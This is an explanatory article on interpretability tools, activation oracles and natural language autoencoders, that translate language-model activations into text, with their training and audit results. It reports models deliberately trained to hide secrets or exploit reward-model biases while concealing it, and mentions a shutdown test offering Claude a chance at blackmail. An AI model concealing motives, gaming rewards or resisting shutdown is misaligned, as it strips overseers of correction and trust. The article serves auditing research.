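# Trusting machine-learning tools that explain other machine-learning models

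## Opaque models and the tools meant to explain them

A machine-learning model is a computer program that is trained on examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The largest models, including the language models behind chatbots, are so complicated that their builders cannot explain in detail how they produce a given answer. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out. One of its newer methods is to train a second model to describe, in ordinary language, what happens inside the first. These descriptions are easy to read, but the model that writes them is also opaque, so it is not obvious when to believe them.

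### From training to activations

A trained model is a fixed formula with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers feed the model examples, measure how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and use an algorithm to adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. Nobody chooses the individual weights. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of interpretability, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

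In a neural network, the formula is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in lists of numbers, combines them using its weights, and passes new lists to the layer above. A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It carries one list per token up through the stack, and the top layer gives a probability for every possible next token. An activation is the list at one layer and one position in the text. The weights are fixed after training, but the activations change with each input, so researchers look at the activations to learn what the model is doing with a particular text.

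Large language models produce many activations, the internal numbers they compute while processing text. Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, has 80 layers and holds 8,192 of these numbers per token at each layer, so a 1,000-token document produces about 650 million. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) puts the activations of large language models in the billions of values.

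Anyone with the model's files can print out all of these numbers. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, borrows the phrase "mathematical glass box" for a system whose every operation a person could in principle follow without learning what the parts contribute to the result. He grades systems by how well a person can inspect them. A system is fathomable if a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is intelligible if a person can at least inspect it piece by piece, as with a long list of rules. Deep neural networks are neither fathomable nor intelligible, only tractable, meaning that a machine can compute every step.

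Opaque models are hard to interpret partly because their numbers do not stand for separate things, which is true even of very small models. *Black box medicine and transparency* (Ordish and Hall, 2020) repeats an example in which a formula for house prices gives the number of rooms a negative weight. The weight is negative because the formula already counts floor area, and buyers in that market prefer a few large rooms to many small ones. Read alone, it would wrongly suggest that an extra room makes a house cheaper. A large network has billions of weights that depend on each other in this way, and the relationships are not simple sums. Many researchers also hold the superposition hypothesis, summarised in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026), that a network represents more concepts than an activation has numbers, so the concepts overlap and each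 number helps represent many of them.

### Secrecy, lack of skill, and scale

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguished three reasons a model may be a black box. A company or state may keep the model's workings secret. The observer may lack the technical skill to understand them. Or machine learning itself, and the scale at which it runs, may prevent even a skilled observer with full access from understanding them.

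A hospital's risk score could be a short decision tree that any doctor could follow, and still be a black box to the doctors because the vendor treats it as a trade secret. Ordish and Hall add that, given the same information, one observer may find a model clear where another finds it opaque. Some participants in their roundtables disliked the term "black box" because they held that every model is interpretable to someone with enough expertise and information. That seems right for the decision tree, but for a large network it confuses following the arithmetic with understanding what the network does, a distinction Zerilli draws. Nobody yet has the expertise to understand a large network in that second sense.

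Tools that describe activations in words address only the opacity that comes from scale. They also need secrecy to be lifted first, because whoever wants a description must be able to copy the activations from the machines that run the model. A customer who uses a model through a website has black-box access, which covers only inputs and outputs. White-box access also covers the activations and weights. Plain English descriptions are at best a partial remedy for lack of skill, because a layperson can read them but judging whether they are true of the network takes as much skill as before.

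### What a reader is, and what it is not

The target model is the opaque model that someone wants to explain. A reader is a second machine-learning model, usually also a language model, trained to take in the target model's activations and produce text about them. Two reader designs matter most.

An activation oracle takes an activation and a question and writes an answer. Karvonen and colleagues illustrate it with a target model trained to play the guessing game Taboo, giving hints towards the word "tree" without ever using it. When they insert the target model's activations into the oracle's input beside a question about the secret word, the oracle's answer contains the word. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, needs no question. Its verbalizer writes a description of the activation, and its reconstructor rebuilds the activation from that description alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni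 and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and describe it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). In both designs, researchers typically build the model that reads the activations from a copy of the target model, so it is about as hard to inspect as the target model itself.

A reader's text can resemble the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer, but that reasoning is the target model's own output and can leave things out. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the method, describes a safety test in which Claude had the chance to blackmail an engineer who was about to shut it down. In some runs Claude wrote nothing about being in a test, while the NLA's text included the line "This feels like a constructed scenario designed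 to manipulate me". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on asking the model afterwards: a follow-up question lets it draw fresh inferences from the whole conversation, and the approach works only if the model answers honestly. Šekrst and Geld think that stated reasoning and a reader's text still share a weakness, because in both cases training has produced words that accompany a process and people take those words for a report on it.

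A reader also differs from the best-known explanation methods of the 2010s, LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017). Both need only black-box access to the target model, a real advantage for outsiders. LIME takes one decision, makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records the target model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving most importance to the copies closest to the original. SHAP takes the gap between the model's output for the case and its average output, and divides it among the input features, crediting each with its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added. Both methods produce a short list of what counted for and against the decision. But each supplies only a surrogate, a simple formula that stands in for the target model around one case, and two systems can produce the same outputs through quite different computations.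 Zerilli grants that explanations of this general sort are often unfaithful to the network's workings, but defends them where the purpose is to justify a decision to someone.

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers fit to detect one property in a model's activations. They collect activations from texts sorted into, say, polite and rude, and find a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* such that the score *w·h + b* is positive when the activation *h* comes from a polite text and negative when it comes from a rude one. The probe takes little compute to run, and anyone can see how it arrives at its score, but it detects only the property it was fitted for. A reader such as an NLA can reveal information that nobody thought to look for, but it can also invent details. In one example from Anthropic, an NLA explanation attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to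 a text that contained nothing like it. A probe cannot make this kind of mistake, though it can be wrong about the property it was fitted to detect. With either tool, finding information in an activation does not show whether the target model uses it.

### From labels to free text

Readers grew out of this older work. Surrogates gave people explanations of single decisions, and probing, which Barez and colleagues say flourished between 2016 and 2019, built up a catalogue of the information that activations hold. Written explanations of a network's parts came with the automated labelling of neurons, the single units in a layer. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in the much older GPT-2. GPT-4 received passages of text marked with the neuron's values and wrote a short label, such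 as "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment", an example given by The Decoder, a technology news site. GPT-4 then simulated the neuron from the label alone, and the label was scored on how well the simulated values matched the real ones. A little over 1,000 neurons got a label that scored 0.8 or more, but the vast majority of labels scored poorly, and humans wrote better ones. OpenAI warned in its announcement, which had the same title, that even a high-scoring label describes a correlation and could fail badly on unfamiliar text. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) accordingly split the claim behind such a label in two. The first part is that the neuron fires on all and only the texts that refer to the concept, and the second is that the neuron plays a causal part in how the model handles the concept.

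A neuron's label is a general claim about one small part of a network, so researchers can test it on as many texts as they like. LatentQA, a 2024 method that trains a language model to answer questions about activations, shifted the target of explanation to the whole activation at one point in one text. Activation oracles followed in 2025 and broadened the training, and Anthropic published its NLAs in May 2026. The newer explanations are far more direct but harder to test by repetition, because a claim about one point in one text doesn't predict anything about other texts.

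### A refused loan

In a hypothetical case, a developer has trained a language model to approve or refuse loan applications, and the model refuses one. The developer copies the activation from just before the model gives its decision and runs its own reader on it. The resulting text mentions irregular income and two late payments in the past year, but not the applicant's nationality. The developer sends this text to an auditor, the consumer credit regulator, and the applicant. Developers already run readers on their own models. Anthropic, for example, used NLAs in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before releasing them.

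The developer can check the most. It can look for the late payments in the application, change the application and run the model again, or alter the activation and see whether the refusal turns into an approval. But it still has no known correct answer to compare the explanation with. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this for their central example, whether a model believes it is being tested. Nobody can observe such a belief, so they could only check that the reader's measurements moved in the expected direction when they made the test more or less realistic.

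How much the auditor can check depends on the access the developer grants. With black-box access, the auditor can submit pairs of applications that differ only in nationality and compare the decisions. This may well expose discrimination, which is arguably the more important finding, but it leaves the reader's account of this refusal largely untested, because the auditor has no activations to run a reader on. With white-box access, the auditor has the activations but also needs a reader. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that an auditor is likely to receive a fine-tuned copy of a model (one trained further for a particular use), and that training a new reader for each copy would cost more than the audit. The auditor will then probably borrow the developer's reader, along with any faults it has.

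The regulator may have the power to demand more than the document it has, but it cannot tell a true explanation from a fluent false one from that document alone. Šekrst and Geld fear that a regulator who has heard that NLAs reveal a model's "true thoughts" will take an explanation as testimony, or the absence of one as exoneration. Here the explanation does not mention the applicant's nationality, but that does not show that nationality played no part in the refusal. Each of Anthropic's NLAs works on activations from a single layer, one position at a time, so nationality could have shaped the refusal at a layer or a word that nobody examined.

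The applicant has the least access, though she knows her own history. Suppose the explanation cites late payments, but she made every payment on time. She cannot tell whether the model misread her application, which would give her grounds for an appeal, or the reader made up the late payments, which would leave the real reason for the refusal unknown. Zerilli argues that an explanation can often be enough for assessing whether a decision was justified, even without revealing the network's workings, if it gives reasons in terms of beliefs and aims, as people do, and tracks how the system behaves. That is a sensible standard, but checking whether the explanation meets it requires running the model on many other applications. She cannot do that, and the party best placed to do it is the developer, which has a stake in the result.

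So we need to find out whether the sentence in her letter is true of the model and who is in a position to know.

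## How one model is trained to read another

Whether the sentence in the applicant's letter is true depends partly on how the developer trained the reader that wrote it. Engineers building a translation system can collect millions of French sentences with their English versions, but nobody has a collection of activations paired with correct descriptions. Researchers instead train activation oracles on questions whose answers they already know from the text the target model was processing. They train NLAs without any answers, and score each description by how well a second model can rebuild the activation from it.

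### Questions with known answers

A language model can describe activations to some extent without special training. In a method called Patchscopes, researchers insert an activation into an ordinary prompt and let an unmodified copy of the model continue the text. But that copy was never trained on inputs where an activation replaces a word, and when Karvonen and colleagues asked such copies yes-or-no questions about activations, their accuracy was close to chance. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) instead trains a model to answer questions about activations. The paper compares this to how developers teach language models to handle pictures, by training them on images paired with questions and answers.

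Barez and colleagues explain that, for each training example, a commercial language model writes an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, that should leave some attribute in the target model's activations. It then writes a question and answer about that attribute. The researchers run the target model on a conversation that contains the instruction, copy the activations, and train the reader model to give the right answer from the activations alone.

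Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reprint one of these examples. A user asks the assistant to work a logical paradox about quantum mechanics into its next response, the assistant agrees, and the user then asks whether it would like to discuss any thought-provoking ideas. The reader has to describe how the assistant engages the user, and the correct answer mentions paradoxes and quantum mechanics. In some examples, the researchers copy activations only from the conversation after the instruction, so the reader has to rely on any traces the instruction left in the activations of later words.

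### Putting an activation into a prompt

Activation oracles use the same basic method but train on far more varied material. An oracle's prompt gives the activations' layer number, then a question mark as a placeholder for each activation, then a question in plain English. To examine the refused loan, the developer might copy one activation from layer 40, leave one placeholder for it, and ask whether the applicant has missed any payments.

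The oracle processes this prompt like any other text until layer 1. There the software changes the list of numbers at each placeholder:

*h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖*

Here *h* is the list the oracle has computed at the placeholder, *v* is the activation from the target model, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a list, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing *v* by its own length keeps its direction but discards its length and any information the length carried. Multiplying by ‖*h*‖ then makes it as long as *h*. If *h* is (0, 5) and *v* is (30, 40), the activation shrinks from length 50 to length 5, becoming (3, 4), and adding it to *h* changes the placeholder to (3, 9). Because activations from different layers differ in length, this scaling lets a single oracle accept all of them without separate calibration.

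The formula came more from trial and error than from a theory of activations. Pan and colleagues replaced the placeholder's numbers with the activation instead of adding the activation to them. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacement, the numbers inside the oracle grew twentyfold during training with the activation inserted at layer 0, and a hundred-thousandfold at layer 1. Adding a scaled activation solved the problem. They preferred layer 1 because inserting at layer 0 lowered the scores of their Llama 3.3 70B oracle by 1 to 11 percent. On two smaller models, the choice of layer made no difference to training loss. Their oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 still uses replacement at layer 0.

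For the openly available models, the oracle is a copy of the target model with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that training adjusts while the original weights stay fixed. Switching the adapter off turns the oracle back into the target model, so the researchers can generate activations during training instead of storing them. Some researchers have trained a model to read a different model's activations, but Karvonen and colleagues cite evidence that a model learns to explain its own computations better than a different model does.

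### A million examples

The training set for the open models holds about a million examples of three kinds.

| Task | Examples | What the oracle has to produce | Where the right answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | The words just before or just after the ones whose activations it receives | The text itself |
| Classification | 336,000 | Yes or no, for instance to whether a review is positive or a statement is true | Labels in seven existing datasets |
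| Questions about instructions | 64,000 | A short answer, for instance to "What is the assistant's tone?" | The instruction in the conversation |

Most of the training set is context prediction, which needs no labels, so more examples can be made from any web page or chat log. The oracle receives one activation or several consecutive ones and has to write the text that comes before or after the words they came from. The text it must write never overlaps with those words, so it cannot succeed by reading off the current word.

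In the classification examples, an oracle that receives the activations of a whole film review can recover the review's words and judge it from those, as any reader would. Karvonen and colleagues call this text inversion. To limit it, in two-thirds of the classification examples they supplied only a single activation. They also varied its position, from one to five tokens before the end of the text, because an oracle trained on only one position performed poorly on others. Across all three tasks, the activations came in equal shares from layers a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way up the target model.

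The variety of training tasks seems to help. On the open model Qwen3-8B, the researchers kept the number of examples at 400,000 and used 60 percent of them for context prediction. Most test scores rose, even though the oracle saw fewer direct questions and answers, and training on the full million examples raised them further. Oracles trained only on questions about instructions were also more erratic. On a test of whether they could tell which gender a model had learned to assume for its user, they scored 91 percent with the best training step size but only 65 percent with the next best. However, these comparisons used the researchers' first choice of task proportions, which they did not tune much.

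In all three tasks, the "known" answer is a fact about a text or a conversation, and nobody has checked that the activation contains it. An activation near the end of a long review might hold almost nothing about the reviewer's opinion. Training would still reward the oracle for the right answer, even if the oracle could only guess it from the topic or the style. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles are not trained to express uncertainty and often answer when their confidence is low.

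### The two halves of an NLA

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target model, which itself stays fixed.

The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt asking for four or five snippets of text that describe an activation. At one place in the prompt, the software inserts the target model's activation in place of an embedding (the list of numbers that represents a token at the bottom of the network). It first multiplies the activation by a constant, because an activation much too small for the verbalizer would fade out in the early layers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest a constant that makes the inserted activation longer than about three-quarters of the activations at that layer, and report that the results are sensitive to this choice. The verbalizer then writes its explanation one token at a time, choosing each at random according to the probabilities it computes,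 so a second run on the same activation can produce a different text.

The reconstructor has only the lower part of the network, up to the layer *l* from which the original activation came. It processes the explanation inside a short prompt that introduces it as a summary of a text, and the software takes the activation at the last token. Šekrst and Geld point out that this activation comes from processing a description inside a prompt, and differs from the one the target model produced when processing the original text. A final step therefore multiplies it by a learned matrix and adds a learned list of constants (together, an affine map) to estimate the original activation. The explanation is the reconstructor's only source of information specific to that activation.

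Most of the NLAs for Claude models read a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a personal blog post, gives the layer for Llama 3.3 70B as 53 of 80.

### Starting from Claude's summaries

Before training the connected copies, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave both halves a warm start, a first round of ordinary training on prepared examples. Without it, the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has not been trained to take a layer-53 activation in place of an embedding.

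To make the training examples, the researchers cut passages of text off at random points and saved the target model's activation at the last token. They then gave Claude Opus 4.5 the same passages and asked it to list the four or five features that would be most useful to a language model for predicting what comes next. One passage, about a purge at the Korean court in 1519, broke off in the middle of the phrase "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty". Claude's summary included the need to complete the dynasty's name, the narrative's move to a cabinet meeting the next day, and the formal chronicle style. The researchers trained the verbalizer to produce each summary from its activation, and the reconstructor to produce each activation from its summary.

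Claude wrote its summaries without seeing the activations, so they are informed guesses, based on the text, about what a model might compute when reading it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. They tried to limit these biases by using mostly web-like text instead of chat transcripts, so that Claude would be less likely to speculate about what an AI assistant was thinking. The summaries' style of short paragraphs with bold headings survives all the later training, and the kinds of things they describe may too. When an NLA explanation describes what a model predicts will come next, it does so partly because the prompt asked Claude to include this in the summaries first used for training.

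### Rebuilding the activation

After the warm start no more summaries are needed. The two halves train together on the reconstruction error

*L* = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²,

where *h* is the original activation, scaled to length 1, and *ĥ* is the version that the reconstructor produces from the explanation. The average runs over many activations and over the explanations that the verbalizer writes for them. In each training step, the software draws a batch of activations, the verbalizer writes several explanations of each one, and the reconstructor turns every explanation back into a list of numbers.

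The rest of the step is ordinary regression for the reconstructor. Its output is numeric, so training can adjust its weights directly to reduce the error.

That doesn't work for the verbalizer, because its output consists of words, which can't be adjusted by small amounts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several outputs and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The reward for an explanation is the negative of its reconstruction error. For the open models, they used a method called GRPO, which compares explanations of the same activation. Suppose the verbalizer writes two explanations of the activation (1, 0). The reconstructor produces (0.8, 0.2) from the first, with an error of 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, and (0.5, 0.5) from the second, with an error of 0.5. The rewards are −0.08 and −0.5, which average −0.29. Training makes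 the wording of the first explanation more likely, because its reward is 0.21 above the average, and the wording of the second less likely.

The actual reward uses the logarithm of the error. The researchers introduced the logarithm when a few unusually large activations in Google's open model Gemma-3-27B were dominating the training. Scaling every activation to the same length later removed this problem, but they kept the logarithm. Informal experiments suggest that the explanations would be better written without it.

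### Keeping the text readable

The verbalizer does not have to write clear English to achieve a low reconstruction error. If training led it to write "teapot teapot seven" for late payments, and the reconstructor to decode that correctly, the error could be as low as with a clear sentence. In some early runs without the warm start, the explanations did degenerate into garbled text while the reconstructions improved.

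The warm start teaches the verbalizer to write readable text, and a penalty discourages it from drifting away from that. At each token, the penalty compares the verbalizer's probabilities for the next token with those of a fixed reference model. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all possible next tokens of *p* log(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the verbalizer's probability for a token and *q* is the reference model's. The sum is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows when the verbalizer puts high probability on tokens that are unlikely under the reference model. Training subtracts a multiple of this sum from the reward, so strange wording is rewarded only if it improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty.

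These measures have worked so far. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French makes the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words. But the writing still gets steadily worse as training continues, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think a private code would probably emerge with enough training. The penalty also has no bearing on accuracy, because a fluent false sentence can be just as probable under the reference model as a fluent true one.

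Another shortcut is to copy out the text. The reconstructor is built from the target model, so it would produce much the same activation if it read the original passage word for word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented complete copies by limiting explanations to under 500 tokens and taking activations from longer passages, but explanations still quote parts of the text.

### What the reconstruction score measures

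An error of 0.08 means little unless one knows how much activations differ from each other in the first place. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore report the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (mean squared reconstruction error) / (mean squared distance from the average activation)

Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers each, and the test set contains two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and the squared distance from each activation to that average is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. If the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.2) for the first and (0.2, 0.8) for the second, the squared error for each is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is therefore 1 − 0.08/0.5 = 0.84.

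A reconstructor that ignored the explanations and always returned (0.5, 0.5) would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the explanations were swapped, so that each activation was reconstructed from the other's explanation, the error would be 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28 and the FVE would be −1.56, much worse than ignoring the explanations.

After the warm start, FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4. The finished NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8. The score grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so going from 100 steps to 1,000 adds about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. People outside Anthropic have obtained similar figures. The developer ceselder reports in *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)* that the score rose from 53 percent to about 78 percent over 800 steps of reinforcement learning.

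An FVE of 0.7 shows that the explanations carry a lot of information about which activation they came from, in a form that this particular reconstructor can use. It does not mean that 70 percent of the sentences are true, or that the text covers 70 percent of what the model was computing. The score also depends on both the explanation and the reconstructor, so a poor result can come from a bad explanation or from a reconstructor that uses a good one badly.

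Large differences between activations also affect the score more than small ones, whatever they represent. Suppose the toy activations had a third number, making them (1, 0, 0.1) and (0, 1, −0.1), and that in the loan model this number recorded the applicant's nationality. If the explanations conveyed the first two numbers perfectly and left out nationality, the error would be 0.01 against a distance of 0.51, and the FVE would be 0.98. But a small number can still decide an outcome if later layers give it a large weight, so a high FVE does not show that the explanations mentioned everything that mattered.

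Results from real NLAs suggest that better reconstruction does not always mean more useful explanations. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE throughout training than those for two smaller Claude models, but did best on four of five tests of whether its explanations recovered known information, though differences between the models make the comparison hard to interpret. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, followed twelve training runs on Qwen3-8B. Mossing also worked on the original NLAs, so had no interest in finding fault with them. All the test scores improved over the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations got worse at revealing the period when a book was written, and at naming a plausible method behind the model's answer to a maths problem it had solved without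 writing out any steps. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that because the explanations have limited room, longer training may replace details useful to an auditor with details more useful for rebuilding the activation.

### Other designs

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that Chalnev independently developed almost the same method, called Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles. Cycle consistency is an idea from translation, where a sentence translated into another language and back should end up close to the original. Chalnev's version also has a warm start, a verbalizer and reconstructor that learn from the round trip, and a penalty on drifting wording. In Chalnev's test, the activation rebuilt from an explanation was closer to the original than to any other in a pool of 1,000 in 95.7 percent of cases. But simple linear probes classified the same activations better than the explanations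 did. Chalnev took the 95.7 percent figure mainly as confirmation that the round trip worked. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) goes further, treating the result as the earliest evidence that this kind of training can identify an activation without describing it, much as a number plate identifies a car without giving its colour.

Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a weighted summary of activations from earlier words. The reconstructor still rebuilds only layer 24. The extra layers helped the verbalizer find concepts that were clearer in lower layers, and on the other tests it did about as well as the standard version or better. Such an NLA could pick up the applicant's nationality from a layer that a single-layer NLA doesn't read. But training rewards the verbalizer for mentioning nationality only if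 doing so helps the reconstructor rebuild layer 24.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the reader's input is the difference between a fine-tuned model's activation and the original model's. Subtraction is meant to remove most of what the models have in common and leave what the extra training changed. The paper also reports that an NLA can read lightly fine-tuned copies of its original model without retraining, and that reconstruction quality dropped noticeably only for the largest model tested. That would help the auditor who receives a fine-tuned loan model and has no reader made for it. Karvonen and colleagues rely on the same kind of transfer, training every oracle on the original model's activations and then applying it to fine-tuned versions.

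*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, developed at the research organisation Transluce, that makes part of the reader open to inspection. An encoder scores each activation against 32,768 learned directions, which the researchers call concepts, keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. A decoder, a copy of the target model with an adapter, receives only a question and these 16 scores in re-encoded form. The encoder never receives the question, so it cannot select concepts to suit the answer that someone is looking for.

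The encoder and decoder first train together on web text. The researchers take a 48-token passage, run the target model on the first 32 tokens, pass the activations of the middle 16 through the encoder, and train the decoder to predict the last 16. Then they freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what the target model assumes about its user, such as whether the user is married. With enough text in the first stage, the answers were about as accurate as those of a LatentQA reader that received the full activations. Without correction, the encoder tends to stop using some of its concepts. In one run, nearly a third stopped appearing for any token until the researchers added a training term that pulls unused concepts back towards current activations.

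Anyone who doubts an answer from such a decoder can look up the concepts behind it. But the concepts' labels come from an automated process like the one OpenAI used for neurons, and they can be puzzling. In one example, the decoder had to say which gender the target model assumed for a user whom the conversation's opening instructions described as having "male-pattern genetic predispositions". The relevant concepts had labels about the names Jeff and Luis. A man's name might be evidence of an assumption about gender, but the list of concepts alone does not show whether the decoder used it that way.

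### Prompted and unprompted explanations

Activation oracles are supervised, because they are trained on questions with known answers, while NLAs are unsupervised after their warm start. In practice, an oracle has the advantage that users can ask it a specific question, and researchers can measure its accuracy on questions held out of training. But researchers can write such questions only where they already know the answer. They can label a review as positive, but they can't label an activation with the target model's real reason for refusing a loan, so an oracle asked for that reason is answering a kind of question it was never trained on.

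An oracle can also base its answer on the question instead of the activation. If the regulator asks whether the applicant's nationality counted against her, the prompt has already mentioned nationality, and the oracle's training data includes enough about discrimination in lending for it to give a plausible yes without detecting anything in the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles and found that scores shifted by around 10 percent when they reworded a question. In one case they asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, and the oracle produced a made-up story about a phrase chosen to be memorable, like a brand name. They add that their training recipe was minimal and used a single narrow set of questions, which probably made both problems worse.

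An NLA gets the same prompt every time, so an unexpected topic in its text cannot have come from the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that this makes its statements stronger evidence. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the NLA's text had mentioned Russian well before the reply, and it is hard to think of a question that would have led an investigator to that finding. The argument works well for broad themes but is weaker for details, because the training objective doesn't require them to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe explanations that name a specific Korean king whom the text never mentions. Naming the wrong king still helps the reconstructor identify the subject as Korean history, so training may well reward it. And if the reconstructor has learned to ignore some kinds of detail, training won't penalize the verbalizer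 for getting them wrong.

Researchers have begun to combine the two approaches. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took NLA verbalizers at several stages of training and trained them further on Pan and colleagues' questions. The resulting oracles beat one trained on the questions alone, but longer NLA training did not reliably improve them. A simpler preparation, in which the model only learns to reproduce the words before an activation, often worked as well and needed less computing. After two or three million such examples, though, the oracles sometimes wrote out the preceding text instead of answering the question.

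Bazzani and Mossing instead added supervision to an NLA. For the last 50 steps of training, a language-model judge rewarded claims it could verify and penalised claims it could show to be false. The share of accurate claims rose substantially, with little loss on most other tests. When the judge was used throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges, presumably because vague claims are harder to refute. The judge can only check claims against the text. For the refused loan, it could penalise an explanation that mentioned two late payments if the application showed none, but it could not check a claim that late payments caused the model to refuse the loan.

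## What reader models have found in tests and audits

Researchers can directly check a reader's account of a model only when they already know the answer. The simplest way to ensure they know it is a planted-truth test, in which they train a target model to keep a secret or have a flaw, then see whether someone using a reader can find it.

### Secret words and bad advice

Karvonen and colleagues tried their activation oracles on four planted-truth tests. Three of the tests used models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. The Taboo models are 20 copies of Google's Gemma-2-9B, each of which hints at its own secret word. Other Gemma copies had learned to assume that their user was a particular gender and to deny knowing this when asked. A copy of Llama 3.3 70B had learned to follow extra instructions without ever mentioning them. These instructions were written in base64, a code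 that turns text into strings of letters and digits.

The researchers prompted each model to reveal its secret, and it replied without doing so. They then asked the oracle one direct question about the model's activations from the prompt. On Taboo, the oracle named the right word 21 percent of the time, against 4 percent for the best earlier white-box tool. On the encoded instructions it scored 59 percent against 52, and it also beat the earlier white-box tools at finding the assumed gender. In the strongest black-box method, the researchers started the user's message with words like "The secret is" and let the model finish it. The oracle beat this method on only two of the three tests.

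The fourth test used six models retrained to give bad advice on one subject, such as risky investments. The oracle described the difference between the retrained model's activations and the original's, and a second language model, acting as auditor, used that description to guess what the extra training was about. The guesses averaged 2 out of 5, the score for naming the subject, while higher scores required identifying that something was wrong with the model. An existing method for reading activation differences did about as well. Karvonen and colleagues count the oracles as the best method on three of the four tests, apparently including this tie.

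The oracles had never trained on activations from a retrained model, so these results are better than they may look. But the oracles still miss a good deal of information. In another experiment, the researchers taught models facts about 100 fictional people, then gave them prompts containing only a person's name. Oracles for the open models named the person's favourite food, sport and so on correctly about 14 percent of the time, up from 5 percent without oracle training. The retrained models themselves got over 80 percent right when asked directly.

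Planted secrets may also be unusually easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training a model on one narrow subject creates strong biases in its activations that simple tools can detect. To weaken such traces, the makers of the Taboo and gender models used ordinary chat for 90 percent of the extra training data, and Karvonen and colleagues used ordinary chat for half of the extra data in the bad-advice models. Commercial models go through much broader training than any of these.

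### A model with a hidden motive

In the NLA auditing game, the task is to identify a model's motive rather than a word. The target is a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 that learned to exploit its reward model, the model that scores answers during training. Its developers first trained it on invented documents about a fake University of Oxford paper, which lists 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. These include giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The developers then trained the target to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

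Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave this model to an auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent could talk to the model and, depending on the condition, use an NLA, search the training data, or use a sparse autoencoder, which splits an activation into a few learned features, each with its own label. The agent won if its report showed that the target model had learned that its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models; listing the habits was not enough.

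In earlier research, agents won this game only with help from the training data. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the target model helped them, but one trained without the invented documents did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained the new NLA only on generic text. According to Anthropic, agents with the NLA and no access to the training data won 12 to 15 percent of the time, while agents without it won less than 3 percent, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the response, and found that the NLA's output described this as a known reward-model bias.

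The NLA also raised the win rate of agents that could search all of the training data. It didn't help agents that could search only the first stage, because a search for "reward model" brought up the invented documents almost at once. It also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found. So it mainly helped agents connect habits they had already noticed to the idea behind them.

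These agents failed in most runs, and there are three other reasons for caution about the 12 to 15 percent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took activations from just below the middle of the network, because earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias there. NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way up produced text about individual biases but never about the reward model, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The NLA also started from the target model's own weights, which already encoded the fake paper's content. A developer would audit its own model this way, but the result does not show that a reader made for the ordinary Haiku 3.5 would have worked. Finally, the researchers changed the marking scheme to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, because they thought the original marking was unfair. They checked the new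 scheme against 22 reports they had graded by hand.

### Two faults traced in Claude Opus 4.6

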